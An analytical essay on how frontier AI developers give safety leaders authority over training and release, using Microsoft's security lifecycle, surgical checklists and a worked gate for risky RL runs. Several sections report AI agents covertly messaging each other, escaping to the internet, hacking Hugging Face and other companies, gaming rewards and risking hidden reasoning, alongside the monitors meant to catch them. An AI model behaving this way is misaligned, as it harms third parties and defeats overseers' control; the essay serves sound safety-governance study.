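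| Post or body | Who serves | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | One employee | Approves relevant decisions | Approves relevant decisions |
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Senior employees | Recommends | Recommends |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Directors | Oversees, with a less explicit power to halt | Can halt |
| Councils, Google DeepMind | Senior employees | Review the response to dangerous capabilities | Judge the safety case |

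Most of these powers are clearer for release than for training, although OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026 happened before release. The documents can also change quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so a new safety leader there should ask which powers the next version will keep.

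Written powers also fail if people ignore them. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

A board's power can also depend on the staff. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Directors who stop an important launch will likewise need enough engineers to believe they have a good reason, although the 2023 dispute was not about halting a particular model.

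### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

OpenAI integrated its safety teams into its research organization in July 2026 by putting them under Mia Glaese. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, which argued that this structure mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left. The safety teams are now two levels below Chen and test the models his organization develops.

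Chen argued for the change by saying that safety work should shape decisions earlier. Some of that work does seem to need this. Johannes Heidecke's work as head of safety systems included rule-based rewards, according to Stan. These use written rules to score a model's answers during training, so they influence the model's behavior long before anyone considers a launch. A separate safety office that sees only the finished model might discover a behavior problem only when fixing it would take weeks of retraining.

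Having the same boss as the engineers can also help safety staff install monitoring tools. OpenAI's monitoring software, for example, inspects a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. To install software like this, safety staff need access to the systems that run the model and help from the engineers who maintain them. Those engineers are more likely to help if the shared boss has made it part of their job.

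The case for separating the safety and research roles is that Glaese has to deliver research as well. Suppose a run needs another week of security work, and waiting would delay an important result. If safety and research had different heads, they would argue about it, and the chief executive would probably hear about the disagreement. One person with both jobs can settle the question alone, perhaps without noticing how much she wants the result. Even if she decides well, there may be no record of the objection.

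Glaese's public comments in August suggest she was willing to accept delays. She said that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the new security requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Help Net Security reported that the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. But the company was still reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, so what happened in August is weak evidence of what she would do in a year without such an incident and with a rival about to launch.

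One person can be responsible for both delivery and safety, as Rickover was in his reactor programme, but the Columbia accident shows the danger of letting a programme control the people who check it. A developer could get most of the benefits of combining delivery and safety, and of separating them, by splitting the safety work. Safety researchers who design rewards and monitoring could stay under Glaese, close to the training teams. The people who decide whether a run or a release has met its conditions could report to someone outside research and have their own testers and computing time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do this job if teams had to consult it and it had the staff to check what they told it.

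### Whether a veto would produce weaker appointees

Giving the head of preparedness a veto over training and release may change who gets the job. A chief executive might be happy to hire a cautious, independent expert to give advice, but prefer someone more accommodating if the appointee could block a launch alone.

Suppose a company plans ten dangerous launches over several years. An expert adviser spots eight of them and persuades the chief executive to stop four. A less expert appointee with a veto spots only four but stops them all. Both prevent the same number of dangerous launches, although the adviser understands the models much better.

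The result depends on the share of warnings, *p*, that the adviser persuades the chief executive to accept. The adviser stops 8*p* launches, and the appointee with the veto still stops four.

| Warnings accepted | Launches the adviser stops | Launches the veto holder stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 4 |

Nobody seems to have measured how often safety advisers win disputes at a frontier developer. The NASA cases include failures in 2003 and 2006 and a success in 2009, but three well-known disputes can't give us an average. Even an average could mislead, because an adviser who won six arguments about minor products and lost two about the company's most important models would have a 75% success rate, though the two launches that went ahead might be the most dangerous.

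The objection to the veto also assumes that a veto always leads to a weaker appointee. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the company appoints the expert anyway. The expert would stop eight launches with a veto, so the average number stopped rises from four to five. As an adviser, the expert would then have to win 62.5% of the arguments to do as well. The objection is therefore strongest at a company where the chief executive chooses the safety leader alone and badly wants the launches. Independent directors would have less reason to avoid a demanding candidate.

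A veto is worth less if its holder is afraid to use it. An appointee who spots four dangerous launches but vetoes only two does no better than an adviser who spots eight and persuades the company to stop a quarter of them. Someone without protection from dismissal could easily hold back in this way. A veto holder with poor judgement may also block harmless launches, and after a few of those the company will want to take the veto back.

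One way around the problem is to have the expert identify the dangers and give someone else the authority to stop training or a release. OpenAI already has part of this arrangement, since the Safety Advisory Group can advise and the board's committee can halt a release. It would work much better if every serious warning from the group went to the committee automatically, since the committee might not otherwise receive it.

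Another option is to require the people who want to go ahead to make the case for doing so. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works like this for security alerts. In the example, each of the expert's eight warnings would stop a launch unless the launch team could show that the danger was not real. Even if the team won the argument over two warnings, the other six would still prevent dangerous launches, and the chief executive could choose the expert without worrying about giving them a veto.

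## Building the requirement into daily engineering work

A safety leader with the authority to stop training runs still can't read the plans for all of them, so on most days engineers have to meet the requirement without the leader's involvement. Microsoft spent more than two years turning an order from its chairman into routine engineering work, and the people who ran the programme described how they did it.

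### Microsoft's order and the halt in development

By early 2002 security failures had angered many of Microsoft's customers. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through its web server software the year before, and a major flaw in Windows XP came to light months after its release, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). On 15 January Bill Gates, then chairman, sent all staff a memo telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. A later Microsoft article acknowledged that many people took the memo for a marketing stunt, but insisted that they were wrong.

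Gates's memo set a priority but didn't explain how to find flaws. Microsoft's Secure Windows Initiative already knew how. It had been training product teams and helping them review their code and designs since early 2000, Steve Lipner, who directed the company's security assurance, told DevX. At the end of 2001, one team went further. Before shipping the Common Language Runtime, which runs programs written for .NET, it did only security work until it was comfortable with the rate of flaws. Lipner thought this had gone well, according to CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. So when Gates's order arrived, the company had a method that at least one team had tested.

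Microsoft then did the same with Windows. By its own account, it ordered more than 11,000 engineers to halt development during a ten-week security effort. ESJ's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) described a month-long course for most of the company's developers, during which work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped. After the training, the engineers looked for weak points in their designs, reread their code and tested it by attacking it.

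Lipner and Howard (2005) explained in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that during this "security push," teams did in a few weeks what they should have spread over the whole project. Windows was already close to completion, so it was too late to start the work earlier. Lipner and Howard thought the disruption to schedules would have been much harder to manage without active support from top management.

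The push also missed a serious flaw in the code that lets programs on different computers call one another. Windows Server 2003 went on sale with this flaw in April 2003, and that August the Blaster worm used the same flaw to spread through older versions of Windows.

### From a single push to a routine

Lipner recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that his group briefed the company's senior leaders in 2004, and that they authorised a permanent process. Microsoft called it the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and required it for software that handles personal information, connects to the internet or runs in organisations such as businesses and schools, but exempted games for very young children.

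Under the SDL, a product team starts by asking the security group for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. The team then does threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker might want and how they might get it. For example, if a program opens pictures from emails, an attacker might send a deliberately malformed picture to try to reach the user's files. The team might make the program check each picture's size and block the part that reads pictures from accessing anything else. Its testers would also know to try malformed pictures.

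Lipner and Howard reported that the security group considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. A team that examines only its code can miss a mistake in the design, such as exposing a service to the internet when only administrators need it. But threat modelling takes judgement, and a hurried team can produce a poor model that looks finished.

Other parts need much less judgement. Older programs in the C language often use a function called strcpy, which copies text from one place in memory to another without checking that it fits. Text that is too long overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. Microsoft banned strcpy and many similar functions in new code and supplied safer replacements, rather than continuing to remind engineers to check the length. It also set up its tools to warn anyone who used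 a banned function within seconds, even an engineer who had never heard of the danger.

Microsoft also built programs that scan code for common mistakes, and it used fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it fails. When outsiders reported a flaw that these tools had missed, staff could update the scanners to look for similar ones. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had paused staff access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests did not cover, and it built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access.

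Two to six months before the software was finished, the security group carried out a Final Security Review. Its staff questioned the product team and checked the bugs the team had judged harmless. For major products, they also tried to break in. If they found many flaws, the product team was supposed to fix them and work out which earlier step had failed. The group reported to the product team and top management on how well the software was likely to withstand an attack, rather than giving it a simple pass or fail.

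Microsoft split the work among three groups. Gates set the priority, and top management, under chief executive Steve Ballmer, accepted the delay to Windows and later made the process mandatory. The security group designed the process, taught it and ran the final review. The product teams built the threat models and reviewed and fixed their own code. Microsoft kept the security group small compared with its engineering staff so that the product teams could not leave security to the specialists.

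### What the vulnerability counts show

Microsoft counted 40 security bulletins that it rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server in the product's first 320 days on sale. It counted 9 over the same length of time for Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through most of the new process.

Lipner and Howard compared the same two products over a full year. They also counted bulletins before and after major updates to two older products, each of which had received a security push before its update. They counted 24 months on either side of the update for the SQL Server 2000 database and 18 months for the Exchange 2000 email server. They considered the results a significant improvement. The web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Windows did not install by default.

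These comparisons don't isolate the programme's effect. Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 were different products that faced different attackers. More people were probably looking for flaws by 2003, which would make the improvement more impressive, but the new product may also have had few users at first, which would make it less so. Bulletin counts also don't show the number of flaws, because one bulletin can cover several. Microsoft rated the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively, on a severity scale it had introduced later. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) answered critics by explaining that the company had applied the same rules to both products, but the people who applied them were Microsoft's own staff.

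The bulletin counts for SQL Server and Exchange compare each product before and after its update, so differences between products don't affect the comparison. However, outsiders may already have found the easiest flaws before the update, in which case the number of bulletins would have fallen anyway. We also can't determine from the counts which part of the process helped, because the training, the reviews and the decision to switch off unneeded features all began at the same time.

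Counting rules alone are unlikely to explain a fall from 40 to 9, so the programme probably did reduce the number of serious flaws. But even Lipner and Howard, who worked on the programme, thought it was too early for conclusive claims.

### How long it lasted

Some of the improvement seems to have lasted. Critical vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products reached a five-year low in 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up*, which partly credited the SDL. In 2014 Microsoft broke up its separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved much of the work into other divisions.

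In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had somehow obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials, and used it to forge their own. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated. In its 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the company had drifted away from the principle in Gates's memo.

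The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it before the break-in. Engineers replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when the company stopped replacing them because a manual replacement had contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. The SDL was mainly a process for finding flaws in software before release, so engineers could have followed it faithfully while colleagues ran the cloud service badly. The board's findings are therefore good evidence that Microsoft lost the priority Gates had set, but weaker evidence that its engineers had stopped doing the checks.

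### The surgical checklist

A check can also reach every workplace without having much effect. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity, while others are meant to start a conversation, for example by having everyone give their name and role.

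*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%.

Ontario then adopted checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed. The results were consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may have helped a little in Ontario,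 but it almost certainly did not halve deaths.

Perhaps many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The study relied on hospitals' own reports that they were using the checklist, which other research gives good reason to distrust. *Implementing a surgical checklist: more than checking a box* (Levy et al., 2012) describes direct observation of 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision checklist every time. No team completed all 13 items, and the average was four.

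The first study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were collecting data. A later Norwegian trial makes it harder to attribute the whole benefit to these factors. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

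Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for teams to learn a new habit. These explanations can all be partly true, but whichever matters most, a completed form is poor evidence that anyone did what it describes.

### Rules for designing the check

Safety leaders should build checks into engineering tools wherever software can decide the answer. Microsoft's tools could recognise strcpy every time, and a program that launches training runs could test for a route to the internet just as reliably. Software is much worse at judging whether a team has thought of the right dangers, and teams will just tick the boxes on a form meant to automate this. Leaders should save people's time for that kind of judgment.

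**The safe way to work should also be the quick one.** Microsoft's engineers had little reason to resist the ban on strcpy, because a replacement was ready. But the company stopped replacing old signing keys because the process was slow and had caused an outage. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited, secure way to run code, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This gave engineers in a hurry an approved way to keep working, which is safer than leaving them to invent their own. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so the people building safeguards did not have to wait behind other teams.

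**A developer could place a trained safety adviser in each training team.** Microsoft's security advisers joined at the planning stage, when designs were still easy to change, and warned managers early if the security work was falling behind. A safety adviser should help the team solve its own problems, because the team will soon stop reading safety documents if the adviser writes them all.

**Every exception should have a time limit.** Some engineers will have a good reason to skip a check, and a rule that allows no exceptions will encourage them to hide what they are doing. The danger is that nobody revisits an exception, which is how some NASA shuttle waivers went ten years without a review. If exceptions expire, anyone who still needs one has to ask for it again.

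### A gate for high-risk training runs

Suppose a developer's policy requires a safety case for high-risk RL runs. An engineer can't tell from this sentence whether her run is high-risk, what she has to show, or whom to ask. The table shows how to turn the sentence into a gate, alongside the corresponding parts of the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Part of the gate | Rule at the imagined developer | OpenAI's guidelines, as reported |
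|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any RL run in which a model above a set capability can run code or use tools, and any new environment added to such a run | Starting or continuing any frontier RL run |
| Evidence | Test results for containment, monitoring and shutdown, a review of each new environment, and a short argument linking them to this run | An argument covering alignment training, containment and monitoring |
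| Reviewer | An engineer from outside the training team, then the head of safety | A colleague who writes a dissent, then senior leaders who can each veto the run |
| Deadline | Two working days, after which the run waits and the chief executive hears about it | A time limit for acknowledging priority alerts, after which the run pauses |
| Exception route | One run, with tighter limits, for at most seven days | None described in press accounts |
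| Record | The launch software stores the settings, evidence, objections and decision | Tamper-proof records of what the AI agents did, and access for auditors |

The engineer's run uses 300 environments, 12 of them new. The launch software detects that the model is above the threshold and can use tools, so it applies the gate automatically. Inside each new environment, it then runs a small program that tries to contact an outside address by every route it can find. In one environment, the program succeeds through an internal package server, a route that an honestly completed approval form would not have revealed.

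The software won't start the run and offers her an approved offline copy of the packages. She switches to it, and the test passes an hour later. She then writes the argument that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor will catch it if it tries, and that staff can stop the run quickly, and she backs each claim with a test result. The monitoring test should include a harmless staged violation to see whether the alarm goes off. Guidance published by American agencies in October 2026 similarly recommends confirming that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

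The outside reviewer notices that nobody has tested the monitor with several agents working together. The head of safety therefore lets the run begin on Wednesday with one agent per environment, and the launch software enforces that limit until the missing test is done. The engineer loses two days but does not have to stop altogether.

Her safety case applies only to this run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, and a new tool changes the context. If she adds a web browser next week, the gate should close again. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied safety cases to training as well as release. It argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development.

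The trigger is probably the hardest part to get right. If engineers decide which runs are high-risk, a team in a hurry will be tempted to call its run a small experiment. OpenAI's August rule for monitoring reduced this problem by covering all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an existing OpenAI model. But the rule still depends on measuring capability. For industry-wide limits, the company has proposed relying partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A trigger based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a model that had become much more capable through RL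 training, so it makes sense to count access to tools as well.

Reviewers have to meet the deadline, but a run must not be approved just because they miss it, or runs would get the least scrutiny when reviewers are busiest. Treating a missed deadline as a rejection would let reviewers block a run by ignoring it. Referring overdue reviews to the chief executive gives reviewers a reason to answer, and the run stays on hold until they do.

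The number of reviewers matters too. If 40 runs a week each need a four-hour review, the developer needs 160 hours of review, or four full-time reviewers. But suppose 32 of the runs use a set-up that the reviewers have already approved, and software can confirm that nothing has changed. A person might then need only 15 minutes for each of those, or eight hours. The other eight runs take 32 hours, so one full-time reviewer can cover everything. Engineers also have a strong reason to use the approved set-up, because they get an answer the same day.

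An exception should state what evidence is missing and add a compensating restriction, such as taking away the model's tools. The launch software would stop the run after seven days unless someone renewed the exception. If half the runs need an exception, the leader should suspect a problem with the gate before blaming the engineers.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 follow several of these rules. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit. This removes the weakness in the company's August rule, which relied on staff to pause a run themselves. By November OpenAI also had software that stops training if it detects a model reaching the internet, and a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's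 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The safety case has to cover the training itself as well as containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several safeguards for training. Staff should use AI agents and manual review to find flawed training tasks, such as those that reward a model for cheating. They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further work. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it. The article also notes that the guidelines apply to RL training and not to internal or public use of a finished model. Connecting a model to the company's own systems would need a different gate.

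The research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can veto the run. This gives the head of safety much more power than the Safety Advisory Group had under the April 2025 framework. The senior leader in charge of the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews. That might influence engineers indirectly if the leader starts asking them about safety as often as about results. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* added that staff should be able to trace later uses of a misaligned model, such as producing training data, because its faults could otherwise spread to other models.

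Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of its current practice, but he doubted that it would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He objected that the vetoes all belong to people at about the same level of management, and he would have given some to the board and to technical staff. This criticism is fair, since two of the three positions with a veto are in research, and the engineers most likely to know about a badly built environment have no veto.

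OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and in November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Its safety cases could still become documents that nobody uses. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that preparing the safety case competently would have revealed the fire hazard. The people preparing it had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

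The dissent report is the part of OpenAI's proposal that best guards against this. A colleague has to look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. This is closer to the conversation in the operating room than to ticking a box on the form. But it could become a formality if the same friendly colleague writes every dissent in half an hour. The developer could choose the dissenter at random from a trained group, allow a full day for the work, and count finding a serious problem toward promotion, even when it delays a launch.

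## Acting after an incident and keeping the change

A gate that delays training runs is easiest to introduce just after an incident. Engineers who doubted the danger have seen an example in their own systems. Managers may already have postponed the next launch, so the gate adds no further delay. The chief executive also has to tell customers, regulators and staff what the company is changing, and a safety leader with a plan ready can supply the answer.

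These advantages don't last. Once the launch has a new date, the check starts to slow work again. People can see that it delayed a run, but not which accident the delay prevented. New engineers arrive who never saw the original accident, and a rival releases a better model. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argued that American drug companies go through a similar cycle, in which a serious error turns a company's attention to safety and that attention later drifts back to developing new drugs.

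Companies don't always forget what they learn from incidents, though. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. But a rocket explosion is obviously a failure, whereas an AI agent breaking out of a test may look like a server fault.

A safety leader should therefore start with whatever will take longest. Suppose that after an accident the executives agree to a network check, which two engineers can build in a fortnight, and to an independent testing team, which will take nine months to recruit. The check will probably be in place before anyone loses interest, but the team may not be, so the leader should get the team's budget approved and its first contracts signed during the same fortnight.

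### The warnings OpenAI missed

The July attack on Hugging Face began weeks earlier on a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's training environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training, which were not supposed to communicate, left messages for one another on this server in May. On 26 May, an agent used the server to fetch something from the internet. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access that month, but the leaders who handled the first security incident did not know about the messages or realise how much they mattered.

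That incident began on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed the server. Staff blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted their tests of the models' hacking skills. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, nearly eight weeks after the agents first accessed the internet.

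OpenAI responded very differently to similar behaviour by its agents. In early July, staff thought the problem was a faulty and insecure server, and testing resumed within days. After 20 July, when they knew that their agents had attacked another company, OpenAI stopped training its newest models. An accident creates support for change only once people recognise it as an accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. A safety leader could make such failures less likely by ensuring that anyone who sees an agent break a rule knows whom to tell, and that the person they tell can stop the run.

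OpenAI already had software that read its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The tests also encouraged the agents to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may have been impossible, and engineers could have checked for this before giving them to agents that rarely give up.

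### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Until that run could restart, researchers had to use smaller runs to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), although the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

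The company had a separate reason to slow work on Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI wrote that from then on, staff had to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, not only its training and testing.

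This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that earlier safety leaders' work had lasted. OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, when Aleksander Madry was head of preparedness, and it already covered cybersecurity. He and his successor had both left the post by 2026, yet a threshold in the framework still created new duties for engineers. However, OpenAI had discovered the Hugging Face attack less than three weeks before, and the same test result might have changed much less without a recent attack.

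The next pause followed the research model's escape to the internet in September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that training and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October. Engineers now had to train frontier models without live internet access.

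During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company's internal tests had raised concerns about safety and alignment. OpenAI was still describing the model as held back on 18 November. The decision did not stop the whole product line. By then, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed a GPT-6.1 Sol and a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra. The cancellation is more useful as evidence because OpenAI released some models while holding back another, so it was at least distinguishing between them.

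In its posts about the pauses, OpenAI uses "we" and does not identify who decided. According to its technical report on the incident, the company was still working out in August who could stop an unsafe activity and who could approve restarting it. OpenAI added that the response had gone through its usual safety review, but that does not establish that the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee ordered a pause. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the August measures to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so at least one research leader defended them in public.

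We therefore can't tell whether Mia Glaese, Saachi Jain or Dylan Scandinaro proposed any of these pauses, wanted them to last longer, or argued against them. The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September would let the head of safety veto a training run. But training restarted three days later, and we don't know from the accounts of the restart who approved it. We can rule out the July reorganisation as a response to the attack, because the press reported the reorganisation ten days before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face.

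### Anthropic's pauses and earlier repairs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and on 30 July reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into real companies' systems. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake.

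On 19 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that after the incidents the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anyone relying on the earlier statement would have thought that only OpenAI had needed to pause work.

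During the pauses, Anthropic built software that detects a model trying to escape from a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company deployed a modified version in its higher-risk RL environments. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but engineers could not use some high-risk environments until someone had reviewed them by hand. Outside testers also had to check that their test environments had no unintended route to the internet and that each task was solvable.

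Anthropic later corrected its account of the causes. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. This gives engineers more to fix, because closing a network connection is enough for an operational failure, but correcting reckless behavior also requires different training. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

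Anthropic's largest changes to engineering work began months before these disclosures. In early April its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet specified security conditions before returning to its old work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* noted that the effort began around the time the company decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of its hacking ability.

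This is the clearest case, in either company's account, of a protective team directing other people's work. Anthropic did not explain who gave the security team that authority, though someone senior presumably had to agree to move 150 engineers. It also did not mention its Responsible Scaling Officer in connection with any of these changes.

Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Engineers had been building environments faster than the company could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their private reasoning, which might teach them to hide that reasoning. During the freeze, each environment's engineers had to test and repair it, and repaired environments needed a new certificate before anyone could use them for training. Reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

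So a company can stop work without a public accident, although Anthropic did have private warnings. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. A safety leader could use such a warning much like an accident, if the people who found it are willing to show it to everyone else.

Anthropic found that human reviewers in the new review process had in some cases dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. The software may have produced so many false alarms that reviewers stopped trusting it, or they may have been in a hurry. Either way, a review can become less effective even when the rule requiring it stays the same. The company responded by making warnings harder to dismiss. The spring effort had also largely missed tests run by outside partners,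 where the incidents happened.

The table lists the main changes at both companies and the most recent account of each.

| Change | Who decided | What engineers had to do | Latest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pauses in RL training | Not public | Move work to isolated systems and monitor it | Large run restarted 28 August; stronger containment and monitoring in place in November |
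| OpenAI's slowing of Astra | Not public; a capability finding prompted it | Monitor all use of Astra with tools | All internal use of frontier models with tools monitored in November |
| OpenAI's September pause | Not public | Train frontier models without live internet access | Training resumed 1 October; internet rule in place in November |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | Not public | Still held back in November |
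| Anthropic's April security effort | The security team directed it; who authorised it is not public | Leave product or research work until the team met security conditions | Most teams had met them by early summer |
| Anthropic's April freeze of RL environments | Not public | Repair environments and have them certified again | Freeze over; certification still being tightened in August |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Not public | Add live blocking and review risky environments by hand | Some environments still paused on 31 August |

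None of these accounts dates from December 2026, so we have to infer that the rules still apply. They also come almost entirely from the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, reported in October that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

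Ending a pause does not necessarily mean that a company has lost interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to restart, and they had new requirements in place when they did. Those requirements will be harder to keep when one of them delays an important model and nobody has had an incident for six months.

### OpenAI's safety leaders since 2023

By then the people who introduced the requirements may have left. In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete described how often OpenAI had changed its safety leaders, and the changes have continued. The table covers the main positions and teams since 2023.

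| Team | Leader | Time in post | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | About 10 months, to May 2024 | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | 7 to 9 months, to July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over; the framework survived |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About 8 months, to March 2025 | OpenAI divided the work among several teams |
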